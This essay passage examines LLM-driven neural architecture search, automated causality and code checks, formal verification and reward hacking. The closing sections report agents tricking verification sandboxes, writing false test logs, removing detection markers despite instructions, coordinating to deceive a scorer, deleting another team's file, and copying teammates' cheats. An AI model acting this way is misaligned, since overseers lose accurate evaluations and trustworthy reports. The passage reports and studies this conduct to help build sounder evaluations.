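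In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) argue for the opposite arrangement, with the language model in charge. Their agent, Sara, uses a Bayesian optimiser as a tool. The optimiser fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to predict the scores of untried settings and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. Sara can accept the optimiser's suggestions, change them or alter the search itself.

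On mathematical test problems with no description, Sara did about as well as a standard Bayesian optimiser, while Centaur did much worse. A description gave Sara a faster start. In a simulation of a chemical reaction, the Suzuki coupling, Sara typically finished within 0.5 points of the best possible yield, compared with 1.3 for the standard optimiser and 20.5 for Centaur. The language model's knowledge led Sara to a promising region, and the optimiser then refined the settings within it. But the simulations are modelled on well-known reactions, where a language model's textbook knowledge should help most. Sara also needs a fixed list of settings, so the result doesn't cover agents that rewrite code.

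These experiments also show how hard it is to separate knowledge from search. Brunzema and colleagues had to disguise their test problems because language models sometimes solved the originals in one try. Even after this, a version of Sara without the optimiser's suggestions identified some of the functions from the results and used prior knowledge of them.

*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) finds that, in tuning models for tabular data, the early lead usually credited to the language model's knowledge came from starting the search with a good default configuration.

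### When the choice of parts matters most

The evidence is more favourable to language models where the main decision is which components to use. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analyses 10,469 experiments in which two agents built collision detectors for dashcam video. The choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in performance, and the settings within an architecture explained 6%. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search.

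This shows that the choice of architecture mattered and that the agents chose better than chance, but not that they designed anything new. Each architecture combined one of six pretrained networks for extracting features, one of five ways of processing them over time and one of four ways of summarising the result, which gives 120 combinations. Most of the benefit came from V-JEPA 2, the only one of the six networks trained on video rather than still images. The best results from random search all used it too.

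### The same language model in two different loops

Xu and colleagues compared ASI-ARCH with OpenEvolve, using the same language model in both but changing the system around it. ASI-ARCH had a success rate of 37.4%, or about 45 usable designs, and OpenEvolve had a success rate of 8.3%, or about 10.

ASI-ARCH's designs were also better. Its lowest training loss was 4.10, compared with 4.35 for OpenEvolve and 4.39 for DeltaNet. Its highest benchmark average was 35.0%, compared with 34.1% and 32.1%. Part of its lead over OpenEvolve comes from having 45 designs to choose from instead of 10. Even if both systems produced designs of the same quality, the best of 45 would lie, on average, about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10 about 1.5.

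So the loop matters a great deal even when the model is the same. But ASI-ARCH's loop includes its own knowledge, about 150 entries from papers on linear attention, as well as code checks and a debugging agent. Xu and colleagues don't remove these one at a time in this comparison. An equal number of attempts also doesn't mean an equal number of language model calls, since ASI-ARCH can make several per attempt.

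In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of the loop's shared record of earlier results. Their agents tried to improve the best public entry in a contest to train a language model that fits into 16 megabytes. After 200 trials, a team of ten specialist agents with a shared record had improved the score by 0.73%, and a single agent by 0.52%. Without the record, the improvement was 0.33%, and only three trials set a new best, compared with 16 for the specialists. Each figure comes from one run, but the result agrees with the Genesys experiment, in which the search made almost no progress when new designs could not build on earlier ones.

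### Where the ideas come from

Xu and colleagues asked a language model to trace every component of ASI-ARCH's 1,773 designs to one of three sources: the entries from the literature, the system's analysis of its own experiments, or an original idea.

| Designs | Literature | Own experiments | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,773 | 51.7% | 38.2% | 10.1% |
| The 105 best | 48.6% | 44.8% | 6.6% |

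The best designs contain fewer original ideas and more that build on the system's own results. Xu and colleagues compare this with human science, where breakthroughs depend on experience as well as reading. A simpler possible explanation is that a design that differs only slightly from a successful parent will probably score well, and a labeller will probably trace it to earlier experiments.

The labels are uncertain. The paper doesn't report a check by human experts, and a language model can't reliably tell whether an idea is new or remembered from the proposer's training data. Some of the "original" ideas may therefore be published ones that were missing from the 150 entries. Conversely, the labeller may have credited the literature with any idea that resembled an entry, even if the proposer used it in a new way.

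Xu and colleagues found that the best designs rely mostly on gates and convolutions, both long established, and rarely on exotic mechanisms such as those inspired by physics. The system doesn't need people to select the literature, although the ideas in it still come from human research. A run of 120 results using entries that GPT-5.5 had compiled reached a best score of 2.55, compared with 2.52 with the human selection.

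### Recombination, or ordinary research?

All this could mean that language models only recombine known parts. Ning and colleagues similarly report that their agents applied and combined known techniques but proposed nothing "as structurally novel as the original Transformer". Only 13.1% of the 1,197 trials came from the architecture category, but Ning and colleagues call this a lower bound because agents working on other parts sometimes changed the network's structure too.

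But human researchers also make progress by recombining earlier ideas. Gated DeltaNet, the human design that ASI-ARCH's judge uses as its standard for a perfect 10, combines the fading memory of Mamba2 with the corrections of DeltaNet, so that its matrix *S* becomes *aS* + *β*(*v* − *aSk*)*k*ᵀ. A labeller would probably trace both parts to the literature and find little that was original. The contribution was seeing that the two ideas complemented each other, making the combination run efficiently and showing that it worked.

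Xu and colleagues don't apply their labels to human papers, so the figure of 10% original ideas is hard to interpret. The share might well be no higher in a typical human paper on linear attention.

The second reading best fits everyday architecture research, most of which consists of small changes to known designs. It fits less well for the rare changes that open up a new family of designs, such as the move from recurrent networks to the transformer. None of these systems has produced such a change, but they have had little opportunity to. Most start from good human designs, train candidates briefly and favour whatever scores well at once, while a radically different design might need long tuning before it could compete.

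*AutoResearch*-style tasks are especially poorly suited to finding a design as new as the transformer was in 2017, because their runs last only five minutes. Newer tests such as *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) ask agents to design algorithms instead. A stricter experiment would use a language model trained only on text from before 2017 and check whether its search arrived at something like the transformer. If it did, recombining existing ideas would have been enough to produce such a design.

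## What do the automatic checkers test, and what does a pass guarantee?

The automatic checkers test whether a candidate's code runs, whether the network can learn at all and whether it respects causality. Most of the tests run the code on a few inputs, so a pass applies only to those inputs. For some properties, including causality, a proof could cover every input, and language models have become good at writing such proofs, but nobody knows how to prove that a design will learn well at scale.

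### Genesys's eight tests

Genesys runs its tests on every new unit and on the whole block while the coder is still writing, before any test training. As Cheng and colleagues describe them, two tests read the code and six run it:

1. The parser test builds a syntax tree from the code and fails if the text is not valid Python.
2. The format test uses the tree to see whether the code follows Genesys's template for units. It also repairs small mistakes, such as a missing setting for the type of number or the device.
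3. The initialisation test creates the network in PyTorch, the programming library that Genesys uses.
4. The forward test passes an input through the network, which reveals crashes and arrays whose shapes do not match.
5. The backward test computes gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts each parameter.
6. The causality test takes a sequence of length *L*. For every position *t* from 1 to *L* − 1, it changes everything after *t* and compares the outputs up to *t* with the original ones. Any difference is a failure.
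7. The differentiability test looks for parameters that training cannot adjust, often because the code creates them and then never uses them.
8. The effectiveness test trains the network for ten steps on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The network fails if its gradients explode, if its loss does not fall, or if it needs about five times the time or arithmetic of a GPT-style model on the same machine.

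Of the designs that failed, 91.0% had an error in one of the tests that run the code and 17.3% had a format error. Some had both, and a serious format error can end the check before the code runs. Many designs crashed during initialisation or the forward pass, or combined arrays of the wrong shape. In a common format error, a unit declared smaller units but never created them. These are ordinary programming mistakes, and catching them early is the main reason most Genesys proposals end in code that runs.

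The effectiveness test runs for only ten steps, so it can catch a network that cannot learn, but not one that learns badly or becomes unstable after a thousand steps. Even with all eight tests, 8.6% of the full system's designs failed later, during test training. The check on computing time uses only one text length, so it does not show how computing time grows with length. Measuring at two lengths would show whether it grows in proportion to the text, as with linear attention, or much faster.

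EvoTreeNAD runs fewer checks. It designs image classifiers, so it doesn't need to test for causality. According to Yu and colleagues, it tests whether the code runs and fits the required interface, then starts a short training run.

### ASI-ARCH's checks and their timing

ASI-ARCH relies more on a language model, which reviews each design's code before test training. The reviewer's instructions, which Xu and colleagues print in full, put causality first, meaning that no position may use information from later ones. The amount of computation must also grow more slowly than the square of the text's length, and the code must process text in chunks and work for any batch size (the number of texts processed at once). The reviewer is told to be lenient about the design's logic, so that unusual ideas survive.

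When the reviewer finds a fault, it saves time by rewriting the code itself, and it marks the design as failed. It approves a design only if it finds nothing to fix. The reviewer is OpenAI's o3, which is also one of the two models that write the designs, so it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. The code can also change after the review, because a debugging agent edits designs that crash in training. The paper describes no second review of those edits.

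The next safeguards against leaks are the monitor, which checks for suspiciously low losses, and a rule that discards any design whose loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's. At 20 million parameters, DeltaNet's loss was 4.57, so the cut-off was about 4.12. The lowest loss among the 105 leading designs was 4.31, well above that.

This rule can catch only large leaks. Suppose a design processes text in chunks of 64 tokens, and a bug gives the last position in each chunk access to the next token. If the network then predicts that one token in 64 perfectly, its average loss falls by about 1.6%. That is well within the 10% limit, but slightly more than the 105 designs' average lead over Gated DeltaNet at 340 million parameters, which was about 1.4%. The rule would also reject a real improvement of more than 10%.

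ASI-ARCH runs a strict causality test only on designs that reach 340 million parameters. It changes later tokens and checks whether the network's internal values for earlier tokens stay the same. About 150 of the 1,350 candidates that passed the first stage reached this size. The 105 designs that Xu and colleagues present as state of the art have therefore passed the test, but ASI-ARCH never ran it on around 1,200 other candidates that passed the first stage.

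The late timing is a bigger problem for the search than for the final results. A leak raises a design's scores, and with them its chance of entering the pool of 50 and becoming a parent. Its children can inherit the faulty code, and the Analyzer may store an explanation of why the supposed improvement worked. Rejecting the design at 340 million parameters does not undo any of this. Xu and colleagues do not report how many of the 150 failed the test, so it is hard to tell how often this happened, if at all.

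Testing every candidate would have taken little computing time. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the test that needs only two forward passes. On a model with 135 million parameters and a short text, it takes at most half a second without a GPU. Even at a minute per design, testing all 1,773 candidates would take about 30 hours, compared with the 10,000 GPU-hours ASI-ARCH used to train them.

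### What each pass establishes

| Check | When it runs | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Genesys: parser and format | While the coder writes | A fact about the code, whatever the input |
| Genesys: initialisation, forward pass, backward pass, causality, differentiability | While the coder writes | A fact about the inputs and settings tried |
| Genesys: effectiveness | While the coder writes | A fact about one run of ten steps |
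| Genesys: observer | While the coder writes | A model's opinion |
| ASI-ARCH: novelty check and code review | Before test training | Mostly a model's opinion |
| ASI-ARCH: monitor and 10% limit | During and after test training | A fact about one training run |
| ASI-ARCH: strict causality test | At 340 million parameters | A fact about the inputs tried |

Only the syntax and format checks give results that hold for all inputs, and they guarantee little, since valid Python in the right format can still do anything. A language model that reviews the code can also consider all inputs. It may notice a line that breaks causality only for texts of more than 5,000 tokens, which a short test would miss. But the model can be wrong, and its answer doesn't show when it is.

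### A causality test in numbers

For example, a text might have four tokens, represented by the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4. At each token, one design outputs the average of the numbers so far. Another subtracts the average of all four numbers from each number, which looks like harmless normalisation. The test changes the last number from 4 to 8.

| Design | Outputs for 1, 2, 3, 4 | Outputs for 1, 2, 3, 8 |
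|---|---|---|
| Average so far | 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 1, 1.5, 2, 3.5 |
| Number minus average of the whole text | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 4.5 |

In the first design, only the last output changes, as causality requires. In the second, all four change, so the first three positions contain information about the fourth.

The leaking design has no attention, so it has no attention mask (the part of the code that hides later tokens) to inspect. Kim and colleagues call mask inspection the standard way to check causality. They tested it by planting 192 leaks in eight public models, with eight kinds of fault at three depths in each. Inspecting the masks revealed none of the leaks, because the faults were elsewhere in the code. Changing the last token and comparing every layer's values before and after revealed all 192, along with the layer where each began.

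Simpler versions of the perturbation test also work well. In a comparison on 96 of these faults, checking only the model's final outputs caught all 96 but could not locate them. A gradient-based method caught and located all of them but required more computation. Shuffling the end of a text and checking whether the loss on the earlier part changed caught 71. This test missed many faults that gave each token access to just one token ahead, because almost none of the earlier tokens were close enough to the shuffled part to be affected.

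### Why one random trial can be nearly conclusive

For a certain kind of code, a test on one random input gives very strong evidence. Suppose a faulty design adds the product *x*₃*x*₄ to its first output. When the test changes *x*₄ from *a* to *b*, the first output changes by *x*₃(*b* − *a*). The test misses the leak only if *x*₃ is exactly zero or *a* equals *b*, which practically never happens with random numbers.

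The same holds for much more complicated formulas built from additions, multiplications, exponentials and similar smooth operations, because these formulas are analytic functions. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. The change in an earlier output is an analytic function of the old and new inputs, so unless it is zero everywhere, random inputs will reveal the leak with probability 1.

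The same reasoning applies to the parameters. If a leak appears for some parameter values, it appears for almost all of them, so a test on an untrained network with random parameters also covers the trained network.

One trial checks only one position *t*, so Genesys repeats the test for every *t*. Kim and colleagues change only the last token, which can miss violations, although they write that this is sufficient to expose any of them. For example, if the output at position 9 depends on token 10 and there is no other leak, changing the last token, token 48, will not reveal it.

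The argument assumes code without branches, a fixed length and exact arithmetic. Real candidates often violate all three assumptions.

### How a leak can escape

Causality tests on short texts have missed leaks in released models. Kim and colleagues found no leaks when they first tested models on texts of 48 tokens. With longer texts, two models leaked: Zamba2-1.2B from position 256 onwards and Nvidia's Nemotron-H-8B from position 128. These positions match the models' chunk sizes. The code processes each chunk separately and then passes information between chunks, but a mix-up between two array axes let information travel from a later chunk to an earlier one. A text that fits in one chunk never reaches that step. ASI-ARCH requires every design to work in chunks, so its causality test is informative only on texts several chunks long.

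(The fault is in the plain PyTorch version of the two models, which runs when certain optional GPU programs are missing. Kim and colleagues could not test the GPU programs, so the leak may not affect the models in commercial use. A fix of two lines removed it from Nemotron-H.)

Kim and colleagues had predicted both leaks by reading the code. Of six implementations of the same chunked calculation, four matched the reference version, and the two that didn't were the ones that leaked. This supports code review, as long as the reviewer reads the whole calculation and not just the masks.

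Random tests can miss a leak that occurs only in certain branches of the code, whatever the input length. If a leak appears on one input in 1,000, a tester has a 90% chance of missing it in 100 random trials and needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance of catching it. A branch that depends on a particular sequence of five tokens is practically impossible to trigger by chance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the odds are about one in 3 × 10²³ for each position in the text.

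Few proposers would write such a branch by accident, but milder forms are common in neural networks. One widely used operation replaces all negative numbers with zero, so it can block a leak for some inputs and let it through for others. VQH's vector quantization can also hide a leak, because a small change in a state may leave the nearest table entry the same.

Starting values can also hide a leak. Designers often set a new gate to exactly zero so that training begins from a familiar network. If the gate controls a leaking path, the path is closed during the test and opens once training begins. The argument about random parameters does not apply, because the gate's starting value isn't random. Repeating the test after training, or with every parameter set at random, would catch the leak.

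Some normalisation layers compute an average over all the tokens of all the texts in a batch, so during training each position receives information about later ones. In evaluation mode, the network uses stored averages instead and the leak disappears, so a test run only in that mode will miss it. In Genesys, blocks also pass on named values, called *Z*, which can carry information between them. A block could keep its own output causal while storing an average of the whole text in *Z*, where the next block would use it. Only a test on at least two consecutive blocks can detect this leak.

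Rounding can hide a small leak or make a model without one appear to leak. In Kim and colleagues' measurements, models without a leak showed a difference of exactly zero, but a leak weaker than about one part in ten billion also shows as zero because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds it away. Such a leak may still cause harm, since training can increase the weights that carry it. False alarms can occur when two runs take different routes through the code. One related check, which compares a model's normal output with its output when it reuses stored results, reported a difference of 0.000185 in a model with no leak.

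A pass can also mean that the network ignores its input. Three Falcon-H1 models showed no difference at any layer, which looked like a perfect result. But they still showed no difference after Kim and colleagues planted leaks in them, because the models had not loaded properly and produced the same output for every text. The team now accepts a clean result as fully reliable only if the same test finds a planted leak in the same loaded model. Similarly, in Genesys, VQH's gate is causal in the published code partly because it moves no information between tokens, which the proposal did not intend.

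### Rice's theorem

No checker can settle causality for every possible program. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), under which no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

This applies to leaks because a perfect leak checker could predict whether any given program will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. For any program *P*, we can write a block that runs *P* for *n* steps when given a text of *n* tokens. If *P* has finished by then, the block adds the last token to its first output. If not, it returns its input unchanged. The block leaks at some length if, and only if, *P* eventually finishes.

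The theorem still allows useful checkers. A checker is sound if it never approves a faulty program, which it can ensure by rejecting any program it cannot verify. Such a checker would reject the strange block above and some harmless ones, but every design it approved would be causal. These extra rejections do little harm in an architecture search, because the language model can rewrite a rejected design in a form that the checker can handle.

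The theorem also concerns programs in general. In a restricted language, the question can be easy or even trivial. At a fixed text length, it can be answered in principle because the number of possible inputs is finite, but there are far too many to try. With the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2's vocabulary, which ASI-ARCH uses, there are more than 10⁹⁶⁰⁰ texts of 2,048 tokens.

### Causality by construction

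The type that Genesys gives to every unit, (*X*, *Z*) → (*X*, *Z*), guarantees nothing about causality, because each unit receives the whole text at once. A stricter template would have the language model write a function for one token at a time:

(state, *x*ₜ) → (new state, *y*ₜ)

The surrounding program would apply this function to the tokens in order. The function never receives a later token, so its code cannot use one, provided the language has no global variables or other side channels. DeltaNet and Mamba2 fit the template naturally, with the matrix *S* as the state. Attention also fits if the state is a growing list of earlier keys and values. With a state that stores all earlier tokens, the function can express any causal calculation, so the restriction excludes no causal design in principle.

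A more convenient language could offer a set of operations that each preserve causality, such as calculations on single tokens, running totals, shifts towards later positions and attention with a fixed mask. Any chain of these operations is also causal. If the second operation's output at position *t* depends only on the first operation's outputs up to *t*, and those depend only on inputs up to *t*, then no later input can affect it. *Transformers are Universal In-context Learners* (2024) proves a lemma of this kind for a general class of causal functions that includes masked attention. This language could not express the design that subtracts the average of the whole text, but it could easily express a version that subtracts the average so far.

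The main drawback is speed. GPUs are slow when they process text strictly one token at a time, so engineers write faster versions of the code that process whole chunks in parallel. Code of this kind went wrong in Zamba2 and Nemotron-H. Someone would have to prove that each fast version always gives the same result as the slow one. If a language model designs a new kind of update, that update might need its own fast version and proof.

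### How far machine-written proofs have come

Until recently, that last requirement would have ruled out the idea, because formal proofs about software took experts years. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

Language models suit this work because a proof assistant checks every step of a proof mechanically. One example is Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it therefore doesn't matter if a model hallucinates, since "the proof checker will reject any invalid proof". Engineers have to trust the checker, a small program, but not the model. *BlockCert* (2025) describes a use of this principle that is older than language models, called proof-carrying code, in which a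 program arrives with a proof that it is safe and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program.

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in formal methods, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, 2026). All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software on random inputs to find bugs. Such a test can show only that the software doesn't crash on the inputs tried. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that no input up to a size limit would cause a crash. In some cases it first had to fix bugs that years of testing had missed.

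According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover inputs under 64 MB in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, they guarantee that the programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that the programmer wrote into the code). They do not establish that the results are correct, so an image library could pass and still decode every picture upside down. The proofs also apply only to the parts of each library that the tests use.

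Claude also wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days for the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Proving that a 180-line block never uses later tokens looks much easier.

### What a proof could cover here

Neither Genesys nor ASI-ARCH requires its proposer to supply proofs, but several of their tests concern properties that can be stated exactly. The simplest is that all arrays have matching shapes. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for writing neural networks in Lean, where an array's shape is part of its type. If a network multiplies arrays of incompatible shapes, Lean rejects it before it runs. This would remove one of the most common causes of failure in Genesys for every allowed input, not just the ones tested.

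Causality is a natural next step, since TorchLean already includes the mask in its formal definition of attention and defines layers like Mamba's as step-by-step recurrences. It also proves that FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention, is equal to the plain definition. A third candidate is memory safety, the main property in the OSS-Fuzz proofs. It matters most for hand-written GPU code, which can read or overwrite the wrong part of memory.

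A proof about a network's definition does not automatically cover the program that runs. George and colleagues treat GPU code as an outside component that their framework does not verify, and they warn that a theorem about exact numbers can fail for rounded ones. They also list ordinary mistakes, such as using the wrong mask or axis, that can result in a valid proof about the wrong calculation. For causality, rounding is less of a worry than GPU code, because an output that never receives a later token can't depend on it, however the hardware rounds. But a GPU program with an error like the one in Zamba2 could leak information from later tokens even when the definition is causal.

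People, or a process they trust, also have to check that the theorem's statement covers what they care about. A valid proof that a block's output is causal would still miss the leak through *Z* unless the theorem mentions *Z*. This check requires reading a few lines instead of millions.

Other goals, such as safe behaviour, have no such statement. Safe behaviour depends on the trained parameters as well as the architecture, and no formula defines it. Formal work on trained language models deals with much narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), for example, verifies a small circuit that closes quotation marks, for a fixed set of 1,280 prompts.

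It is hard to prove that a design will learn well, for a different reason. An engineer could write down the claim that a design will reach a loss below 2.5 after training on a particular 15 billion tokens, but the only known way to establish it is to do the training. Even then, the result would be weak evidence about other data or larger models. A design can also have the provable properties without being good. The placeholder that Genesys puts in unfinished units has matching shapes, respects causality and makes no memory errors, but it learns nothing because it returns its input unchanged.

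## How can a candidate earn a high score without being a better design?

A score only approximates design quality, so a candidate can score well without being better wherever the two differ. Some candidates have an accidental fault that raises their score, and selection keeps them. Others contain code that a language model wrote to exploit the scoring after inferring how it works. Both are forms of reward hacking, but a defence against one may not stop the other.

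Xu and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their own system, describing training a model and running benchmarks as "a costly, indirect chain vulnerable to reward hacking".

### Selection needs no intent

Suppose the quality of candidates follows a normal distribution, and one candidate in 200 has an accidental fault that adds four standard deviations to its score. A search of 20 candidates has a 90% chance of containing no faulty ones. A search of 1,773 candidates, the size of ASI-ARCH's, would contain about nine faulty ones. The best design without the fault would then score about 3.4 standard deviations above average and the best faulty one about 5.5, so a faulty design would almost certainly win.

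Faulty designs would also fill most of the top ten, from which ASI-ARCH draws parents. Their children would inherit the fault, and later rounds would refine it. This can happen without any deliberate cheating by the language model, and it becomes more likely as the search gets longer.

A fault in the code raises the score every time someone retrains the design, whereas the gain from a lucky training run disappears.

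### Code aimed at the scoring

A proposer that can read the evaluator's code, or learn about it from error messages and past scores, may notice what the evaluator fails to measure. Sometimes a proposer needs only the task description. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a computer terminal, and found that frontier models could hack 323 of them (16%) with no other information.

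MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports many cases from 2026 that look deliberate, with models reasoning explicitly about how their work is scored. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports an extreme case from July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages during a cybersecurity test while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

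One way to distinguish an accidental fault from a targeted exploit is to ask whether the proposer would have written the same code if the evaluator didn't have the flaw. If so, the fault is accidental and matters only because selection favored it. Otherwise, the code is a targeted exploit. The difference matters when engineers repair the evaluator, because accidental faults don't adapt, while a capable proposer can look for another flaw to exploit. Telling the proposer not to cheat can reduce targeted exploits but has no effect on accidental faults.

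A high score alone does not show whether a candidate is a better design. A model's written reasoning can provide a clue, but it sometimes omits what influenced the model.

### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | By accident, through selection | What a capable proposer could add | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information leak | A programming mistake gives the model access to later tokens | Leaks that the checker is unlikely to catch | A causality test, or text the model generates |
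| Unequal compute | Designs that do more work per token score higher | Designs that take advantage of how the limits are set | A comparison at equal training time |
| Tuning to the search benchmarks | Designs that suit those particular questions survive | Changes aimed at known questions | New benchmarks |
| Persuading a language-model judge | Designs with appealing code or descriptions survive | Descriptions written for the judge | A ranking without the judge |
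| Interfering with the scoring code | A candidate changes something that the scorer also uses | Direct changes to the measurement | Scoring on a separate system |

Unequal compute is the easiest problem to overlook, because the design does perform better. ASI-ARCH trains every candidate on the same number of tokens and stops only runs that are more than twice as slow as the DeltaNet baseline. A design can therefore use nearly twice as much computing time as DeltaNet without a penalty in the measured part of its fitness. All five finalists trained more slowly than DeltaNet, as one would expect under this rule. A fixed time limit, as in Karpathy's autoresearch, removes this incentive but favours designs that suit the GPU used.

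### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

The best-documented case comes from a search for faster GPU programs, or kernels, rather than architectures. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to rewrite common neural network operations. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that the rewritten code ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard code.

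Outside users discovered the problem within days. One measured a threefold slowdown. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle error in the code and pointed out that Sakana's two benchmark runs had given very different results. Another user inspected the kernels and found that some had bypassed the correctness check through a memory fault in the evaluation code. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which Sakana admitted this and wrote that such a system "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

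A search that generates many kernels and keeps the fastest would favour one that skipped the work, whatever the reason. The published accounts don't establish that any model intended to produce such a kernel.

KernelBench, the standard collection of kernel-writing tasks, checks each kernel on random inputs, but *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that some of its tasks have nearly the same answer for every input. One task asks for the average of a softmax, an operation that turns *n* numbers into *n* positive numbers that sum to one, so the average is always 1/*n*. A kernel that ignores its input and returns 1/*n* is correct and extremely fast, but it doesn't show that the system can write a fast softmax.

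Sakana's team rebuilt its evaluation and published the results that September in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The team first ran an improved system on 200 of the old tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, but some kernels had false speedups of 50 to 120 times. Without the flawed tasks, the average was 1.49 times.

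The new evaluation tests each kernel with several starting states and input settings, and measures its running time in more than one way. It also includes realistic uses, such as running a small image classifier. On these tasks, the system's kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as standard code in the forward pass.

Compiling a kernel for testing on a GPU takes at least a minute, so Lange and colleagues first use language models to screen out bad kernels. The screeners were 82% accurate on compilation, 80% on memory access and 73% on numerical correctness, compared with 50% for guessing, though each figure comes from only 30 kernels. This accuracy is good enough to save GPU time, but an evaluator that relied on the screeners alone would still accept many faulty kernels.

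### Agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system from Sakana AI and academic partners, keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Its developers reported that an agent sometimes wrote a false log that made it look as if it had run and passed its tests. The log then became part of the agent's context, so the agent continued as if the code worked.

The false logs may have been ordinary hallucinations. But when the team gave the system the goal of reducing them, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect them, despite an instruction not to. This looks much more like a targeted exploit. The developers found it by examining the recorded changes to the agent's code. The agent could edit the code that produced the evidence against it, so a better detector that relied on that evidence would have had the same weakness.

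Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, measured reward hacking more systematically. Their system, AIDE², improves a research agent by rewriting its code. They had several versions of the agent speed up GPU kernels, which the agents could time only in isolation. They then put the finished kernels into real training programs and measured how much of the speedup remained. They counted a result as reward hacking, regardless of intent, when the isolated speedup did not carry over.

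The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 32% for the final agent and 39% for an agent developed by people. Each agent had 38 tests, so these rates correspond to 21, 12 and 15 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is fairly good evidence of an improvement, but the difference between 12 and 15 could easily be chance.

The final agent also contained a patch for a fault in one task's hidden scoring script, which crashed on every test case whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair was useful, but it also suggests that the agent's code could affect the hidden scorer, and the same access could have allowed a harmful change.

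There seems to be no published case of a language model deliberately exploiting the evaluator in an architecture search. This may be partly because few people have looked. Checking for it would mean reading the code of a thousand or more candidates, and the published results mostly cover the few that survived.

### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. It counts cases where an agent tampers with a scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store deleted a file that another team was still using.

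| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The ranges are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, for example), so the order of neighbouring models means little. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too big to be due to chance.

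These rates don't carry over directly to architecture search. Gray Swan's scenarios cover general office and software work, and a proposer that writes network blocks may have fewer or different opportunities to cheat. But an architecture search makes many more attempts and keeps the ones with the highest scores. Even at a rate of 0.8%, about 14 of 1,773 attempts would involve cheating, and selection would favour them if cheating raised the score.

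### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

When several proposers share an archive, one proposer's exploit can also become an example for the rest. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass. An honest agent could submit the correct program anyway or report the faulty test.

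Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, a language model reviewed each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agents saw the cheats in the file, nearly always labeled "rejected", and 34% of these agents still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat encourages more cheating in two ways. The "accepted" label acts as permission, and the code shows a method that works. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but later agents can still see the method.

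In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall rate at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. In a separate experiment with small teams, warnings worked less well once the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

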